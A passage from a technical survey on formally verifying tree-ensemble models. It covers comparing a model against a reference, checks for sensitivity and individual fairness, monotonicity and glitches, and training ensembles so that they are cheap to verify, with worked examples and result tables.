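This guarantee is usually better than the one for arbitrary models, but it is still poor. With ten features, halving the bound on the shortfall takes 4,096 times as many queries. The advantage disappears if only one of the two models is readable.

This argument for readability is flawed because the fast methods rely on a model's structure, and a model can have that structure without being readable. A single tree with 100,000 leaves is too large to read, but comparing it with an eight-leaf reference takes at most 800,000 checks. An additive model with 1,000 curves is also easy to compare but hard to read. If its curves come from boosted trees that each use one feature, the model is also a tree ensemble.

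Whether a model counts as simple also depends on the question. Bassan and colleagues list results showing that, for a single tree, finding the smallest set of feature values that forces a prediction is NP-complete, while counting how many inputs keep the prediction when some features are fixed is easy. For a linear model, the first task is easy and the second is intractable. Letting two linear models vote makes all the explanation tasks they studied intractable.

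Opaque models can also be compared exactly. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) describes FIPE, a method that removes trees from an ensemble, reweights the rest, and proves that the smaller ensemble predicts the same class as the original for every possible input. It first chooses weights that make the two ensembles agree on a finite set of points, then uses a mixed-integer program to search the whole input space for a point where they disagree. It adds any such point to the set and chooses new weights, repeating until the program proves that none exists.

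On ensembles of 1,000 trees, FIPE kept 79 trees on average and needed fewer than 200 of these searches to reach a proof. Earlier pruning methods that kept the same number of trees agreed with the original on at most 86% of test inputs. The whole procedure took seven and a half hours for a model of house prices with 16 numerical features, and ten minutes for a model of criminal reoffending with only 12 yes-or-no features and so 4,096 possible inputs. These comparisons are probably easier than most, because the smaller ensemble contains only trees from the original and so adds no new thresholds. They also show only whether the class ever changes, not how far apart the scores are. Still, both models in each comparison were opaque, and the result covered every input.

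Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that many models are often about equally accurate on a task, so a developer may be able to choose a readable one without losing much accuracy. That is not always possible. In the income survey described in the first section, 500 boosted trees explained twice as much of the variation as a single tree.

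The cause of a large deviation is easier to find in a readable model. An additive model's score is a sum of one contribution per feature, so Wei and colleagues could trace the deviation to capital loss and then see the dip in a plot of that feature's curve. For a forest, the search returns an input and the size of the deviation, but the cause may be spread over hundreds of trees. A person reading a model may also notice a fault that no one thought to search for. The ease of computing a maximum deviation is a good reason to choose the readable model when two are about equally accurate, but a weak reason to reject an opaque model whose upper bound is already low enough for its purpose.

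### What a large deviation means

A large deviation is not necessarily an error in the new model. In the mortgage example, one large deviation seemed to come from an error in the new model and the other from an error in the reference. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the maximum deviation as a reason to investigate and advise against using it as a score for choosing between models. A small deviation doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that copies the reference's mistakes will also stay close to it.

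The result also depends on which reference the assessor chooses. The reference tree for the Lending Club data was correct 79.8% of the time, no better than predicting that everyone repays. A developer could deliberately choose a reference that hides a model's faults, and Wei and colleagues recommend documenting the choice openly to make this harder. For tasks such as driving, where no simple model covers every situation, they suggest comparing the model with simple rules for particular situations, such as stopping or turning when there is an obstacle ahead.

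Boxes around data points can contain impossible inputs. Some of the worst cases in the Adult Income data included a female husband. One in the Lending Club data had an annual income of $100 and a debt-to-income ratio of 999%. Formulas link debt, income, interest and monthly payments, and such an input may violate them. The maximum over possible inputs may therefore be much smaller than the reported maximum. A mixed-integer program could exclude combinations like these with linear constraints. The plausibility rule that Parmentier and Vidal built from an isolation forest would exclude too much, because it also removes rare but possible inputs, which the certification set is meant to include.

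### Later work on comparing models

Members of the same IBM group later worked on describing where two models differ instead of finding the size of the largest difference. In *Interpretable differencing of machine learning models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) fit a single readable structure that approximates both models and refine it where the models' outputs diverge. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) labels a sample of inputs according to whether the two models agree, trains a decision tree on the labels, and turns each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule. These methods work for any kind of model, including those too large for a solver. But they learn from samples, so they can miss a small region of disagreement, and they provide no upper bound on the difference.

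*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) replaces the worst case with an average. It certifies, at a chosen confidence level, whether an updated model makes more errors than the current one on the inputs it will actually receive. The method uses the fact that an input on which both models agree adds nothing to the difference between their error rates, whatever the correct answer is. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of inputs, their error rates can differ by at most two percentage points. This suits a company that wants to know whether an update will do harm overall. But the certificate would hardly change if the new model failed badly on one input in a million, which is the kind of input a maximum deviation search looks for.

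## Checking the whole input space: sensitivity, fairness and abrupt jumps

Maximum deviation measures how much two models' outputs differ at the same input, whereas fairness checks compare one model's outputs at two inputs, which can lie anywhere in the input space.

### Sensitivity and individual fairness

For an ensemble to be sensitive, two inputs that differ only in chosen features must get clearly different outputs. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, define "clearly different" with a margin p. They convert each score s to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and require one input to have a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. In terms of scores, one must be at least δ and the other at most −δ, where

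δ = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p))

The worked ensemble is sensitive to x2. If x1 is below 4, raising x2 from 2 to 7 lowers the score from 2 to −2, so the probability of acceptance falls from 88% to 12%. If x1 is 4 or more, changing x2 alone changes the score by only 1 and never changes the decision. An auditor who tested only applicants with x1 of at least 4 would miss this sensitivity.

When the chosen features are protected attributes, sensitivity is also called causal discrimination, and it violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. Passing the test is a narrow guarantee. A model that never receives an applicant's sex automatically passes a test for sensitivity to sex, even if it relies on an occupation that mostly women hold. Ahmad and colleagues note that there are many competing definitions of fairness.

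### Pseudo-Boolean constraints

A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a linear constraint over true-or-false variables, such as 3a + 2b − c ≥ 2. To search for a sensitive pair, Ahmad and colleagues represent each of the two inputs with one variable per threshold test, and require the inputs to agree on every feature that may not change. Each input also has one variable per tree node, which is true if the input visits that node. The root's variable is always true, and further constraints determine the path from there. For example, if the input visits a node and the test there is true, it must also visit the "yes" child. Two constraints on weighted sums of the leaf variables then require one input's score to be at least δ and the other's to be at most −δ.

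Leaf values are fractions, so the encoding multiplies them by a precision factor α and rounds them to whole numbers. It always rounds in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find, so if the solver finds no pair, none exists. The scores of a pair it does find may fall short of δ by up to (m + 1)/α, where m is the number of trees. Ahmad and colleagues used α = 10m and p = 0.15, which limit the shortfall to little more than 0.1 and make δ about 0.62, so the two inputs in any pair their tool reports still belong to opposite classes.

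They tested each feature of each model separately, with a limit of one hour. These are average times per feature for some of the models:

| Model | Trees, depth | Pseudo-Boolean | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20, 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| RNA sequences | 80, 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| MNIST, two digits | 50, 6 | 15 s | timed out | timed out |
| ijcnn1 | 60, 8 | 331 s | timed out | out of memory |
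| HIGGS | 100, 8 | 1,188 s | timed out | timed out |

Z3 was the solver for both the pseudo-Boolean and the SMT versions, so the difference between them comes from the encoding. The comparison with Veritas is less even, because Veritas had to find the largest possible difference between two scores, which is harder than finding one pair whose difference exceeds a margin. On ijcnn1 and HIGGS, the pseudo-Boolean search also reached the time limit for some features.

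### Two copies in one mixed-integer program

Pseudo-Boolean constraints are awkward to combine with an objective, such as a preference for realistic inputs. Varshney and colleagues, from the same group at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, therefore returned to MILP in 2026. They started with two copies of the encoding described earlier, setting the test variables equal for every feature that must stay fixed. This encoding alone was slower on average than the pseudo-Boolean search, so they added constraints that guide the solver without removing any solutions.

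The constraints concern leaves whose paths never test a changing feature. Both inputs reach such a leaf or neither does, so its two variables must be equal. Subtracting one score requirement from the other then cancels all these leaves. In the worked ensemble, if only x2 may change, Trees 1 and 2 drop out and a single constraint on Tree 3 remains:

(w₁ − 3w₂ + 2w₃) − (w₁′ − 3w₂′ + 2w₃′) ≥ 2δ

The primes mark the second input. If x1 is below 4, Tree 3 can output +1 and −3, a difference of 4. Otherwise it can output +1 and +2, a difference of 1. So no sensitive pair can have a δ above 2, and the proof uses only one of the three trees. Any feasible pair would do, but the solver also maximises the difference between the two scores because an objective helps it choose which branches to explore.

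The program also extends to models with several classes. The user names two classes, one for each input, and each must be at least g times as probable as any other class at its input. A factor of g in probability becomes a margin of ln g in the scores, so the constraints stay linear.

Varshney and colleagues ran their tool, SViM, on 1,290 questions about two-class models, with one processor core and an hour per question. SViM never timed out, while the pseudo-Boolean tool timed out on 205 questions and the plain MILP on 153. On average, SViM was about five times as fast as the pseudo-Boolean tool and eight times as fast as the plain MILP. On 538 questions about models with several classes, SViM again never timed out, while the plain MILP timed out on 256.

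The earlier scale of up to 800 trees of depth 8 combines figures from different models. The ensembles of 800 trees had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and the two-class models of depth 8 had 60 trees.

The search became faster when more features could change at once. The two inputs must agree on all the other features, so the fewer of these there are, the fewer shared settings there are to search. Fairness checks usually change a single attribute, so they are among the slower cases.

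### Counting the affected regions

One sensitive pair doesn't show how much of the input space is affected. Naik and colleagues therefore divide the input space into regions along the ensemble's thresholds and count the affected ones. A region is affected if changing only the chosen features, and crossing at most d thresholds, leads to another region whose score differs by more than a gap G.

In the worked ensemble, let x2 be the chosen feature and G = 3. The two regions with x1 below 4 score 2 and −2, a difference of 4, so both are affected. In the other four regions, changing x2 moves the score by only 1, so two of the six regions are affected in total. If x1 is the chosen feature and d = 1, five regions are affected. The exception is the region with x1 below 4 and x2 at least 5, because its only neighbour along x1 has the same score of −2.

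Counting pairs is harder than finding one because a search can stop at the first pair, while a count must cover every region. Anyone can check a proposed pair by computing two scores, but nobody knows a similarly short proof that a total is right. In practice, SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, while programs that count solutions manage much smaller ones.

Naik and colleagues use algebraic decision diagrams for counting. Such a diagram tests true-or-false variables in a fixed order and ends in a number, like a decision tree in which identical branches have merged. Software can add and subtract diagrams directly. One pass from the ends of a diagram back to its root counts the variable settings that lead to any chosen set of numbers.

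A single diagram for a whole ensemble usually becomes too large, so their tool, XCount, treats each pair of settings of the chosen features separately. For x2 in the worked ensemble, one setting is "below 5" and the other "at least 5". Fixing a setting prunes the trees. For each tree, XCount subtracts one pruned version from the other, then adds up the differences across the trees. Trees 1 and 2 contribute 0. Tree 3 contributes 1 − (−3) = 4 if x1 is below 4 and 1 − 2 = −1 if not. Only the difference of 4 exceeds 3, so the affected inputs are those with x1 below 4, which make up one region on each side of x2 = 5.

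A feature with several thresholds produces several pairs of intervals, and the lists of regions affected by each pair can overlap. For x1, comparing "below 4" with "4 to 6" gives two affected regions, and comparing "4 to 6" with "at least 6" gives four. The region with x1 between 4 and 6 and x2 below 5 is in both lists, so adding their lengths gives six when only five distinct regions are affected.

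XCount estimates the size of the combined list from a random sample of the affected regions. The sampling probability p starts at 1. For each new list, XCount removes from the sample any region that is also in the new list, then adds each region in the new list with probability p. A region's chance of being in the sample therefore doesn't depend on how many lists contain it. When the sample exceeds a fixed limit, XCount halves p and drops each sampled region with probability one half. The estimate is the final sample size divided by p.

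A size limit of about 6,600 regions gives an estimate within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability, even if billions of regions are affected. But the proof of this guarantee fails for small counts. As printed, the procedure draws a random number of regions from each list even when p is 1. With only two affected regions, the sample would be empty about 13% of the time and the estimate would be zero. To show that no region is affected, a verifier should check that every list is empty, since the diagrams give the size of each list exactly.

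The tests used 3,194 instances from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. These are the numbers that each method solved:

| Method | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| One diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate solution counter | 579 |
| Ganak, an exact solution counter | 721 |
| XCount | 1,552 |

XCount solved more than twice as many instances as the next best method, but fewer than half of the total. It solved fewer than half of the instances with more than 400 distinct thresholds, the largest of which had 4,597. Where Ganak provided an exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it.

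All these tests used d = 1, which allows every possible change to a yes-or-no feature such as sex, but only moves between neighbouring intervals for a numerical feature such as age. A score that changes steadily across a forty-year age range might therefore not count as sensitive.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Counting regions is a poor way to apply this rule, because regions differ in size and in how many people they contain. In the worked ensemble, the regions affected by x2 are a third of all regions but cover 40% of the square, and they could contain all of the applicants or none. Adding a threshold that barely changes the score also changes the count, because it splits regions.

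Counts of affected regions are more useful for comparing versions of a model, provided that all versions use the same regions. Naik and colleagues compared models trained on the Adult Income data with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on complicated trees. To give every model the same regions, they divided the input space at the thresholds of all the models. Stronger regularisation reduced the number of affected regions, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

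### Conditions under which a model is fair

A lender may also want to know for which applicants the model provably ignores a protected attribute. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, generate such guarantees as short logical conditions. For example, any two customers with a monthly salary above $4,000 who differ only in sex would get the same answer.

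Their method first computes a set of boxes containing every input whose class could change with the protected attribute. It then looks for conditions that avoid all the boxes, starting with single comparisons. It keeps the comparisons that are safe and combines the others into longer conditions. If x2 is the protected attribute in the worked ensemble, the only box is x1 < 4, so the first round returns "x1 is at least 4". If x1 is the protected attribute, no condition exists, since changing x1 can flip the decision at every value of x2.

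The user can stop after any round, and the conditions found so far are still sound. If the method runs to the end, its conditions cover everything outside the boxes, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially.

Calzavara and colleagues tested 18 random forests with sex as the protected attribute. The forests were small, with 5 to 13 trees of depth 5 or 6. After six rounds, the conditions covered all the sampled inputs outside the boxes for 16 of the 18 forests. These are the shares of inputs left without a guarantee:

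| Dataset | Held-out people | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.3–1.4% | 11–35% |
| Health | 0.8–2% | 3–26% |
| German credit | 23–42% | 35–57% |

The boxes may include inputs whose class never changes, so these figures are upper limits on discrimination. Far more random inputs than real people lack a guarantee, which suggests that the forests respond to sex mainly in parts of the input space with little data.

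### Monotonicity

Some rules require a model to be monotone in a feature, meaning that raising the feature never lowers the output. For example, a higher income should never reduce a credit score. Checking this directly means comparing two inputs, and Kumar found that the logic solver needed 480 seconds to do so for a monotone version of the lateral-spreading model.

Monotonicity is much faster to prove when every tree is monotone, because a sum of functions that never fall cannot fall either. Kumar checked the 100 trees separately, each in under a second, and so proved that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. If a tree fails its check, however, the whole model may still be monotone. For example, if one tree drops by 1 at some threshold and another rises by 2 at the same threshold, their sum still rises.

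*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives a method for testers who can only query a model. It trains a decision tree on the model's outputs, uses a solver to find pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity in the tree, and checks those pairs on the model itself. A pair that fails this check is a real violation, but finding none does not prove that the model is monotone, because the tree only approximates it.

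### Glitches

Many real relationships are not monotone. Health risks, for example, can be high at both very low and very high body weight. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for a more suspicious pattern, in which the output jumps and then jumps back as one feature rises slightly. Their example is an admissions model that rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65.

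A glitch is a set of three inputs that differ in only one feature, where the middle input scores lower than both of the others or higher than both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs. In the worked ensemble with x2 = 2, the score is 2 just below x1 = 4, −3 at x1 = 5 and 1 at x1 = 6. The jumps are 5 and 4 and the distance is just over 2, so the magnitude is just under 2. This glitch is the rejected interval that does not appear in any of the three trees.

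The two thresholds behind a glitch can come from the same tree, because a single tree can split on the same feature twice and output, for example, 3, −1 and 2 over successive intervals. Chandra and colleagues state that the thresholds must come from different trees, which is too strict.

Deciding whether a glitch of a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into an ensemble with one extra control feature. When this feature is low or high, the score is the number of clauses that the other features satisfy. In between, the score is 0. The drop to 0 and the rise back both equal m only if some assignment satisfies every clause. In ensembles of stumps, sensitivity is still hard to decide, but glitches are easy to find because the other features add the same amount to the scores of all three inputs being compared. A verifier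 therefore only has to scan the steps of one feature at a time.

The search tool, Vikriti, puts three copies of the ensemble into one mixed-integer program and requires the class to change and then change back. Chandra and colleagues ran it on 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees and found a glitch in at least one feature of every model. On ten of the models, a logic solver timed out on every feature. The minimum magnitude was only 0.001, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1, so the results also include gradual reversals that may be legitimate.

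Glitches were much rarer near real data. Around sampled test points, ten of the models had about 5,400 robustness violations but only 177 glitches. In most of the robustness violations, nearby training points also belonged to different classes, so a change of class was expected.

One example of abrupt jumps comes from a model that predicts breast cancer from images of cells. One feature measures how dented the cell outlines are. As it rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, with all other measurements fixed, the predicted probability of cancer falls from 80% to 29% and then rises to 71%. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this is an anomaly.

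### Counterexamples far from any real person

That example also shows a common weakness of searches over the whole input space: they can return impossible inputs. No patient could have a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, because a standard error cannot be negative. Nor could the area of the largest cells, 654, be smaller than the average area, 699. Similarly, two models that classify handwritten digits had no glitches near the sampled test images, but the search over all inputs found glitches in about 250 pixels of each.

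Varshney and colleagues make the same objection to sensitive pairs. In one pair from a digit model, changing a few pixels changes the prediction from 3 to 8, but both images are meaningless blobs. In a more useful pair, the model correctly classifies an image that looks like a real 3, but changing 20 pixels makes it classify the image as an 8 with high confidence.

When the solver returns an impossible input, the alarm may still be valid, because another point in the same region may be realistic. Varshney and colleagues therefore measure how far the data are from the region, not from that input.

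Two methods help the solver find more realistic pairs. The first estimates the share of the data in each interval of each feature and multiplies these shares together. The solver maximises the logarithm of this product, which is a linear objective. The second finds boxes, each defined by up to three features, that contain no data points, and prevents the solver from using inputs inside them. Without either method, the average distance from the data to the sensitive region was 0.57. It fell to 0.26 with the first method, 0.31 with the second and 0.17 with both.

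An objective only ranks the pairs, so if the solver finds none, the model is still provably insensitive over the whole input space. Forbidden boxes remove inputs from the search, so a proof does not cover those inputs.

Suppose the worked ensemble has ten known applicants. Four have x1 below 4 and x2 below 5, one has x1 between 4 and 6 and x2 below 5, and five have x1 of at least 6 and x2 of at least 5. The first method treats the features as independent, so it estimates that 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of applicants have x1 below 4 and x2 of at least 5, although none of the ten do. The second method forbids that box, and the solver then reports that the model is not sensitive to x2. But the model would reject a new applicant at (2, 7) and accept the same applicant at (2, 2).

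A box that is empty in a sample may not be empty in the population. If a box holds 0.3% of all applicants, about one in twenty samples of 1,000 will include nobody from it, and the German credit data have only 1,000 records. The solver searches a very large number of boxes and can keep up to 1,500 empty ones, so some of the forbidden boxes probably contain real people.

Rules that follow from the meaning of the features, such as the formulas that link debt and income, are safer. Excluding inputs that break them loses nothing, because nobody could submit such inputs honestly. An attacker could still send them, but a check on incoming data can reject them before they reach the model.

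Excluding regions with few data is particularly risky when checking fairness. Calzavara and colleagues argue for checking all inputs partly because representative test data are often hard to collect for minorities. A box with no data may describe a group the lender has rarely served, and a search that excludes the box would miss discrimination against that group.

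## Training ensembles that are cheap to verify

The methods so far take a trained ensemble as given and try to search its leaf combinations quickly. A developer who knows a model will need a proof can instead restrict training to make the proof easy. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call this verifiable learning in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* and apply it to a restricted kind of model, the large-spread ensemble.

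### Thresholds that are far apart

An ensemble is large-spread for changes of size k if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

The worked ensemble fails this condition for every k, because Trees 1 and 3 both split x1 at 4. Moving Tree 3's x1 threshold to 8 makes the thresholds on x1 4, 6 and 8. These are at least 2 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for L∞ changes smaller than 1. Only Tree 3 uses x2, so x2 adds no further restriction.

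If each feature can move by at most k, its possible values form an interval of length 2k, which cannot contain thresholds on that feature from two different trees. Around any given input, each feature can therefore affect the path through at most one tree. An attacker can find the highest reachable leaf of each tree separately, changing only the features needed to reach it, and then combine these changes without conflict. Under L∞, the combined change is only as large as the largest single one. The highest score in the neighbourhood is therefore exactly the sum of each tree's highest reachable leaf. For ordinary ensembles, this sum is the loosest of the bounds.

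For the input (4.2, 7) and a distance of 0.5, the best leaves in the original ensemble add up to 3, as they did around (3, 7), although every input in the neighbourhood scores −2. In the modified ensemble, Tree 3 gives −3 throughout, so the best leaves add up to 3 − 2 − 3 = −2, and the input (3.9, 7) reaches that score.

However, the modified ensemble is a different model. It rejects every input with x1 between 6 and 8 and x2 of at least 5, which is a tenth of the square. This region includes (7, 7), which the original accepts.

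The developer has to choose k before training. For changes larger than k, the sum of the best leaves is still a sound bound, but it may be loose. Checking a global property such as sensitivity is still NP-hard for large-spread ensembles, because the stumps that encode subset sum in the hardness proof each use their own feature and so are large-spread for every k.

### Votes, sums and shared budgets

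Calzavara and colleagues started with forests in which each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change to the input that makes the tree vote for the wrong class. All votes count equally, so the attacker does best by flipping the trees that need the smallest changes until they form a majority. Suppose a forest of five trees is large-spread for changes of up to 2, and the trees need changes of 0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 5. Flipping the first three takes a change of 1.2 under L∞, 1.9 under L1 and √(0.3² + 0.4² + 1.2²) = 1.3 under L2. The verifier only has to traverse each tree once and sort the results, so for a forest with N nodes and m trees it takes O(N + m log m) steps under any of these distances.

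*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by the same group, extends the method to boosted trees, which can affect the score by different amounts. A small perturbation may change one tree's output but barely affect the score, while another tree may affect the score a lot but need a large perturbation. Under L∞ the attacker can make all these changes at once, so this trade-off doesn't matter, and verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Under the other distances, the changes share one perturbation budget, which brings back the knapsack problem that makes stumps hard to verify. Verification stays NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, because stumps on separate features are always large-spread.

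For these distances, the verifier fills in a table like the one in the approximate method for stumps, with one row per tree and one column per unit of budget. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it grows with the budget's value and not just its number of digits. If distances are not whole numbers, the verifier multiplies them by a power of ten and rounds in the attacker's favour. Each extra digit of precision makes the table ten times larger.

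The published NP-hardness theorem also includes L0, but that part appears to be a mistake. The L0 budget is the number of features the attacker may change, so the table never needs more columns than there are features, and the same algorithm runs in polynomial time. But the spacing condition is much stricter under L0, because the attacker can move a changed feature to any value. No distance between thresholds is large enough, so no two trees may share a feature.

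### Two training methods

On the datasets Calzavara and colleagues used, any two trees from an ordinary random forest broke the condition, because the trees kept reusing the same informative features, often with the same thresholds. Their algorithm therefore has to alter trees as well as select them. It trains two to six times as many trees as it needs, picks one at random, and repeatedly adds the tree that clashes with the chosen ones on the fewest features. Where two thresholds are too close, it moves them apart by a small random amount. If clashes remain after a fixed number of rounds, it discards the new tree.

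This algorithm can run out of trees before the forest is complete. Dividing the features into groups and training a smaller forest on each group makes failure less likely, because trees from different groups share no features and so can't conflict, but each tree then sees only some of the features. With the largest input changes tested, training 101 trees of depth 6 took 13 seconds on a malware dataset and half an hour on a web spam dataset.

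For boosted trees, the method slightly modifies LightGBM, a widely used boosting library. Once a tree splits a feature at some threshold, later trees may not split that feature within 2k of it. If k = 0.9, Tree 1's threshold of 4 would prevent later trees from splitting x1 anywhere from 2.2 to 5.8. Training stops early if no useful split is left. Later boosted trees can partly make up for a split that the rule prevented, but nothing corrects the damage when the algorithm moves a threshold in a random forest after training.

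### Accuracy and speed

The next table compares ensembles of 101 trees at the largest L∞ change tested on all three kinds of model. The Fashion-MNIST task is to tell T-shirts from dresses, and the MNIST task is to tell 2s from 6s. The boosted experiments did not include REWEMA, the malware dataset. The last three columns give verified accuracy.

| Dataset (change) | Accuracy: ordinary forest | Accuracy: large-spread forest | Accuracy: large-spread boosted | Verified: ordinary forest | Verified: large-spread forest | Verified: large-spread boosted |
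|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (0.015) | 96% | 92% | 97% | 50–52% | 89% | 88% |
| MNIST (0.015) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% | 99% |
| REWEMA (0.015) | 98% | 88% | – | 78% | 88% | – |
| Web spam (0.0006) | 94% | 85% | 97% | 81% | 82% | 96% |

The large-spread forests lost up to ten percentage points of accuracy. On REWEMA, the ordinary forest relied on a few numerical features, and the large-spread forest had to rely more on categories and rankings. In smaller forests of 25 trees with depth 4, the accuracy loss was at most two points.

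The boosted ensembles avoided most of this loss. In a separate test, the developers compared large-spread boosted ensembles with ordinary ones, tuning the size of each model up to 500 trees. Under L∞, the two kinds were equally accurate on all three datasets. Under L0 and L1, the large-spread models lost at most one point of accuracy on the image data and three on web spam.

Verification was usually much faster. These are the times for 500 test inputs at the largest change tested, first for an ordinary boosted model with an existing tool (Silva for L∞, mixed-integer programming for L0 and L1), then for a large-spread model of the same size with the new verifier:

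| Dataset | L∞ | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,448 s → 4 s | 23 s → 1 s | 39 s → 4 s |
| MNIST | 3 s → 3 s | 23 s → 1 s | 46 s → 4 s |
| Web spam | 2,142 s → 4 s | 902 s → 2 s | 424 s → 5 s |

On MNIST, Silva was as fast as the new verifier at this change and faster at a smaller one, a result the developers could not explain. Silva did much worse on the voting forests. Verifying the whole MNIST test set took Silva about four hours and left 190 images undecided, while the new verifier finished its large-spread forest in 129 seconds.

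These times are for different models as well as different tools, and much of the gain probably comes from the models. On a large-spread ensemble, Silva's initial sums of leaves are already exact under L∞, so it could certify every robust input without splitting any boxes.

### Robust training has a different aim

Large-spread models were often harder to fool as a side effect, whereas robust training pursues that goal directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed how a tree chooses its splits. If an attacker can move each feature by up to ε, any training point within ε of a threshold can end up on either side. Their method scores each possible split by the worst result the attacker could cause. In their ten-point example, one split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify all ten, while another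 classifies seven correctly whatever the attacker does.

Finding the exact worst case for every possible split would take too long, so for boosted trees the method checks only four cases: no points move, all the points near the threshold go left, they all go right, or they all swap sides.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: robust | True radius: ordinary | True radius: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
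| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| HIGGS | 76.0% | 70.9% | timed out | timed out |

Robust training lowered accuracy by 0 to 8.5 points, and the largest gain in robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy. But the mixed-integer solver that computed the exact radii timed out on both the ordinary and the robust models for HIGGS and web spam. Robust splits can use the same threshold in many trees, so they may not remove any of the conflicts that make verification slow.

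Later methods made robust training faster. GROOT, from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), quickly computes the worst-case Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed the classes are after a split. It is about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier method that runs an iterative solver for each split. Across the six datasets in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, GROOT forests were at most three points less accurate than ordinary forests. On card-fraud data, they raised verified accuracy from 10% to 76% with no loss of accuracy, though the allowed change to the input was only 0.00015. They took about as long to verify as ordinary forests.

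With the training method Chen and colleagues used for the Twitter spam detector described earlier, the smallest L∞ change that fools a boosted model was on average 2.78 times as large as with ordinary training and 1.25 times as large as with the 2019 method. In the spam experiments, training against larger changes generally lowered accuracy and did not always make the model more robust.

*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) searches for the best whole tree instead of choosing one split at a time, as is usual. A single tree is easy to verify however it was trained, but an ensemble might be more accurate. Robust splitting is compatible with spaced thresholds, since it changes which splits training prefers, while spacing restricts which splits are allowed. The developers of the large-spread boosted models suggest combining the two methods but did not test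 the combination.

### How many trees can share a feature

The spacing rule limits the number of trees that can use each feature. If features range from 0 to 1 and k is 0.1, at most five trees can split on the same feature. Ten features then allow 50 uses in total, so if each tree uses five features, the ensemble can have only ten trees. At k = 0.01, up to 50 trees can use each feature. The real limit is often lower because useful thresholds may be crowded into a small part of the range, as happened on web spam, where some important features are zero for most pages.

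The main experiments favoured the method in this respect because their datasets have between 254 and 784 features. Two Twitter datasets test it with fewer features, one for spam accounts with 15 and one for spam links with 25. The large-spread boosted models lost at most two points of accuracy on these datasets, and the verifier proved three security rules for every test input in at most 12 seconds per rule. Two of the rules concern only changes to features that a spammer can alter cheaply, eight in one dataset and four in the other. These rules are less restrictive than a limit on changes to every feature, because features that cannot change need no spacing.

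The changes tested were also small, at most 0.03 on MNIST, or about eight of the 255 grey levels. Chen and colleagues trained their robust MNIST models for changes of 0.3. For changes that large, the required spacing would let only two trees split on each pixel. The results therefore support large-spread boosting for small changes and many features, but they don't show that it would work for large changes or for a credit model with a dozen numerical inputs.

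### Shrinking a trained ensemble

A developer can also make an existing ensemble easier to verify by replacing it with a smaller one that provably makes the same predictions. FIPE, the pruning method described earlier, guarantees this for every input. *PINE* (2026) requires agreement only on a region calibrated to contain typical inputs. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the region's boundary so that new inputs from the same source fall inside it at a chosen rate. Mixed-integer programs then have to prove that the pruned and original ensembles agree throughout the region.

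If the small ensemble and the original agree throughout a neighbourhood, a proof that the small ensemble's predicted class never changes there also holds for the original. With PINE, the neighbourhood must therefore lie inside the calibrated region. The calibration guarantee fails if the data change, and an attacker can choose inputs outside the region.

Vidal and Ferry call the broader idea of training for easy verification "verifiability by design", but their main examples are neural networks.

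## What limits the size of ensemble that can be verified

Few developers space their thresholds to make proofs cheap, so a verifier usually has to take an ensemble as ordinary training left it. How large that ensemble can be depends heavily on the question, as these published results show:

| Question | Method | Model | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest input that flips one prediction | MILP | 1,000 boosted trees, depth 4 | 0.7 s | Devos and colleagues |
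| Nearest input that flips one prediction | MILP | 300 boosted trees, depth 8 | 44 min | Devos and colleagues |
| Highest score over all inputs | MILP | Forest of 500 trees, about 326 leaves each | 19 min | Mišić |
| Whether any house price reaches $10 million | SMT | 320 boosted trees, depth 3 | 20 hours | Sato and colleagues |
| Whether a sensitive pair exists | MILP | 800 trees, depth 5 or 6 | under an hour | Varshney and colleagues |
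| List of every reachable region, 784 features | Enumeration | 5 trees, depth 10 | unfinished after 72 hours | Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani |

### Growth with the size of the model

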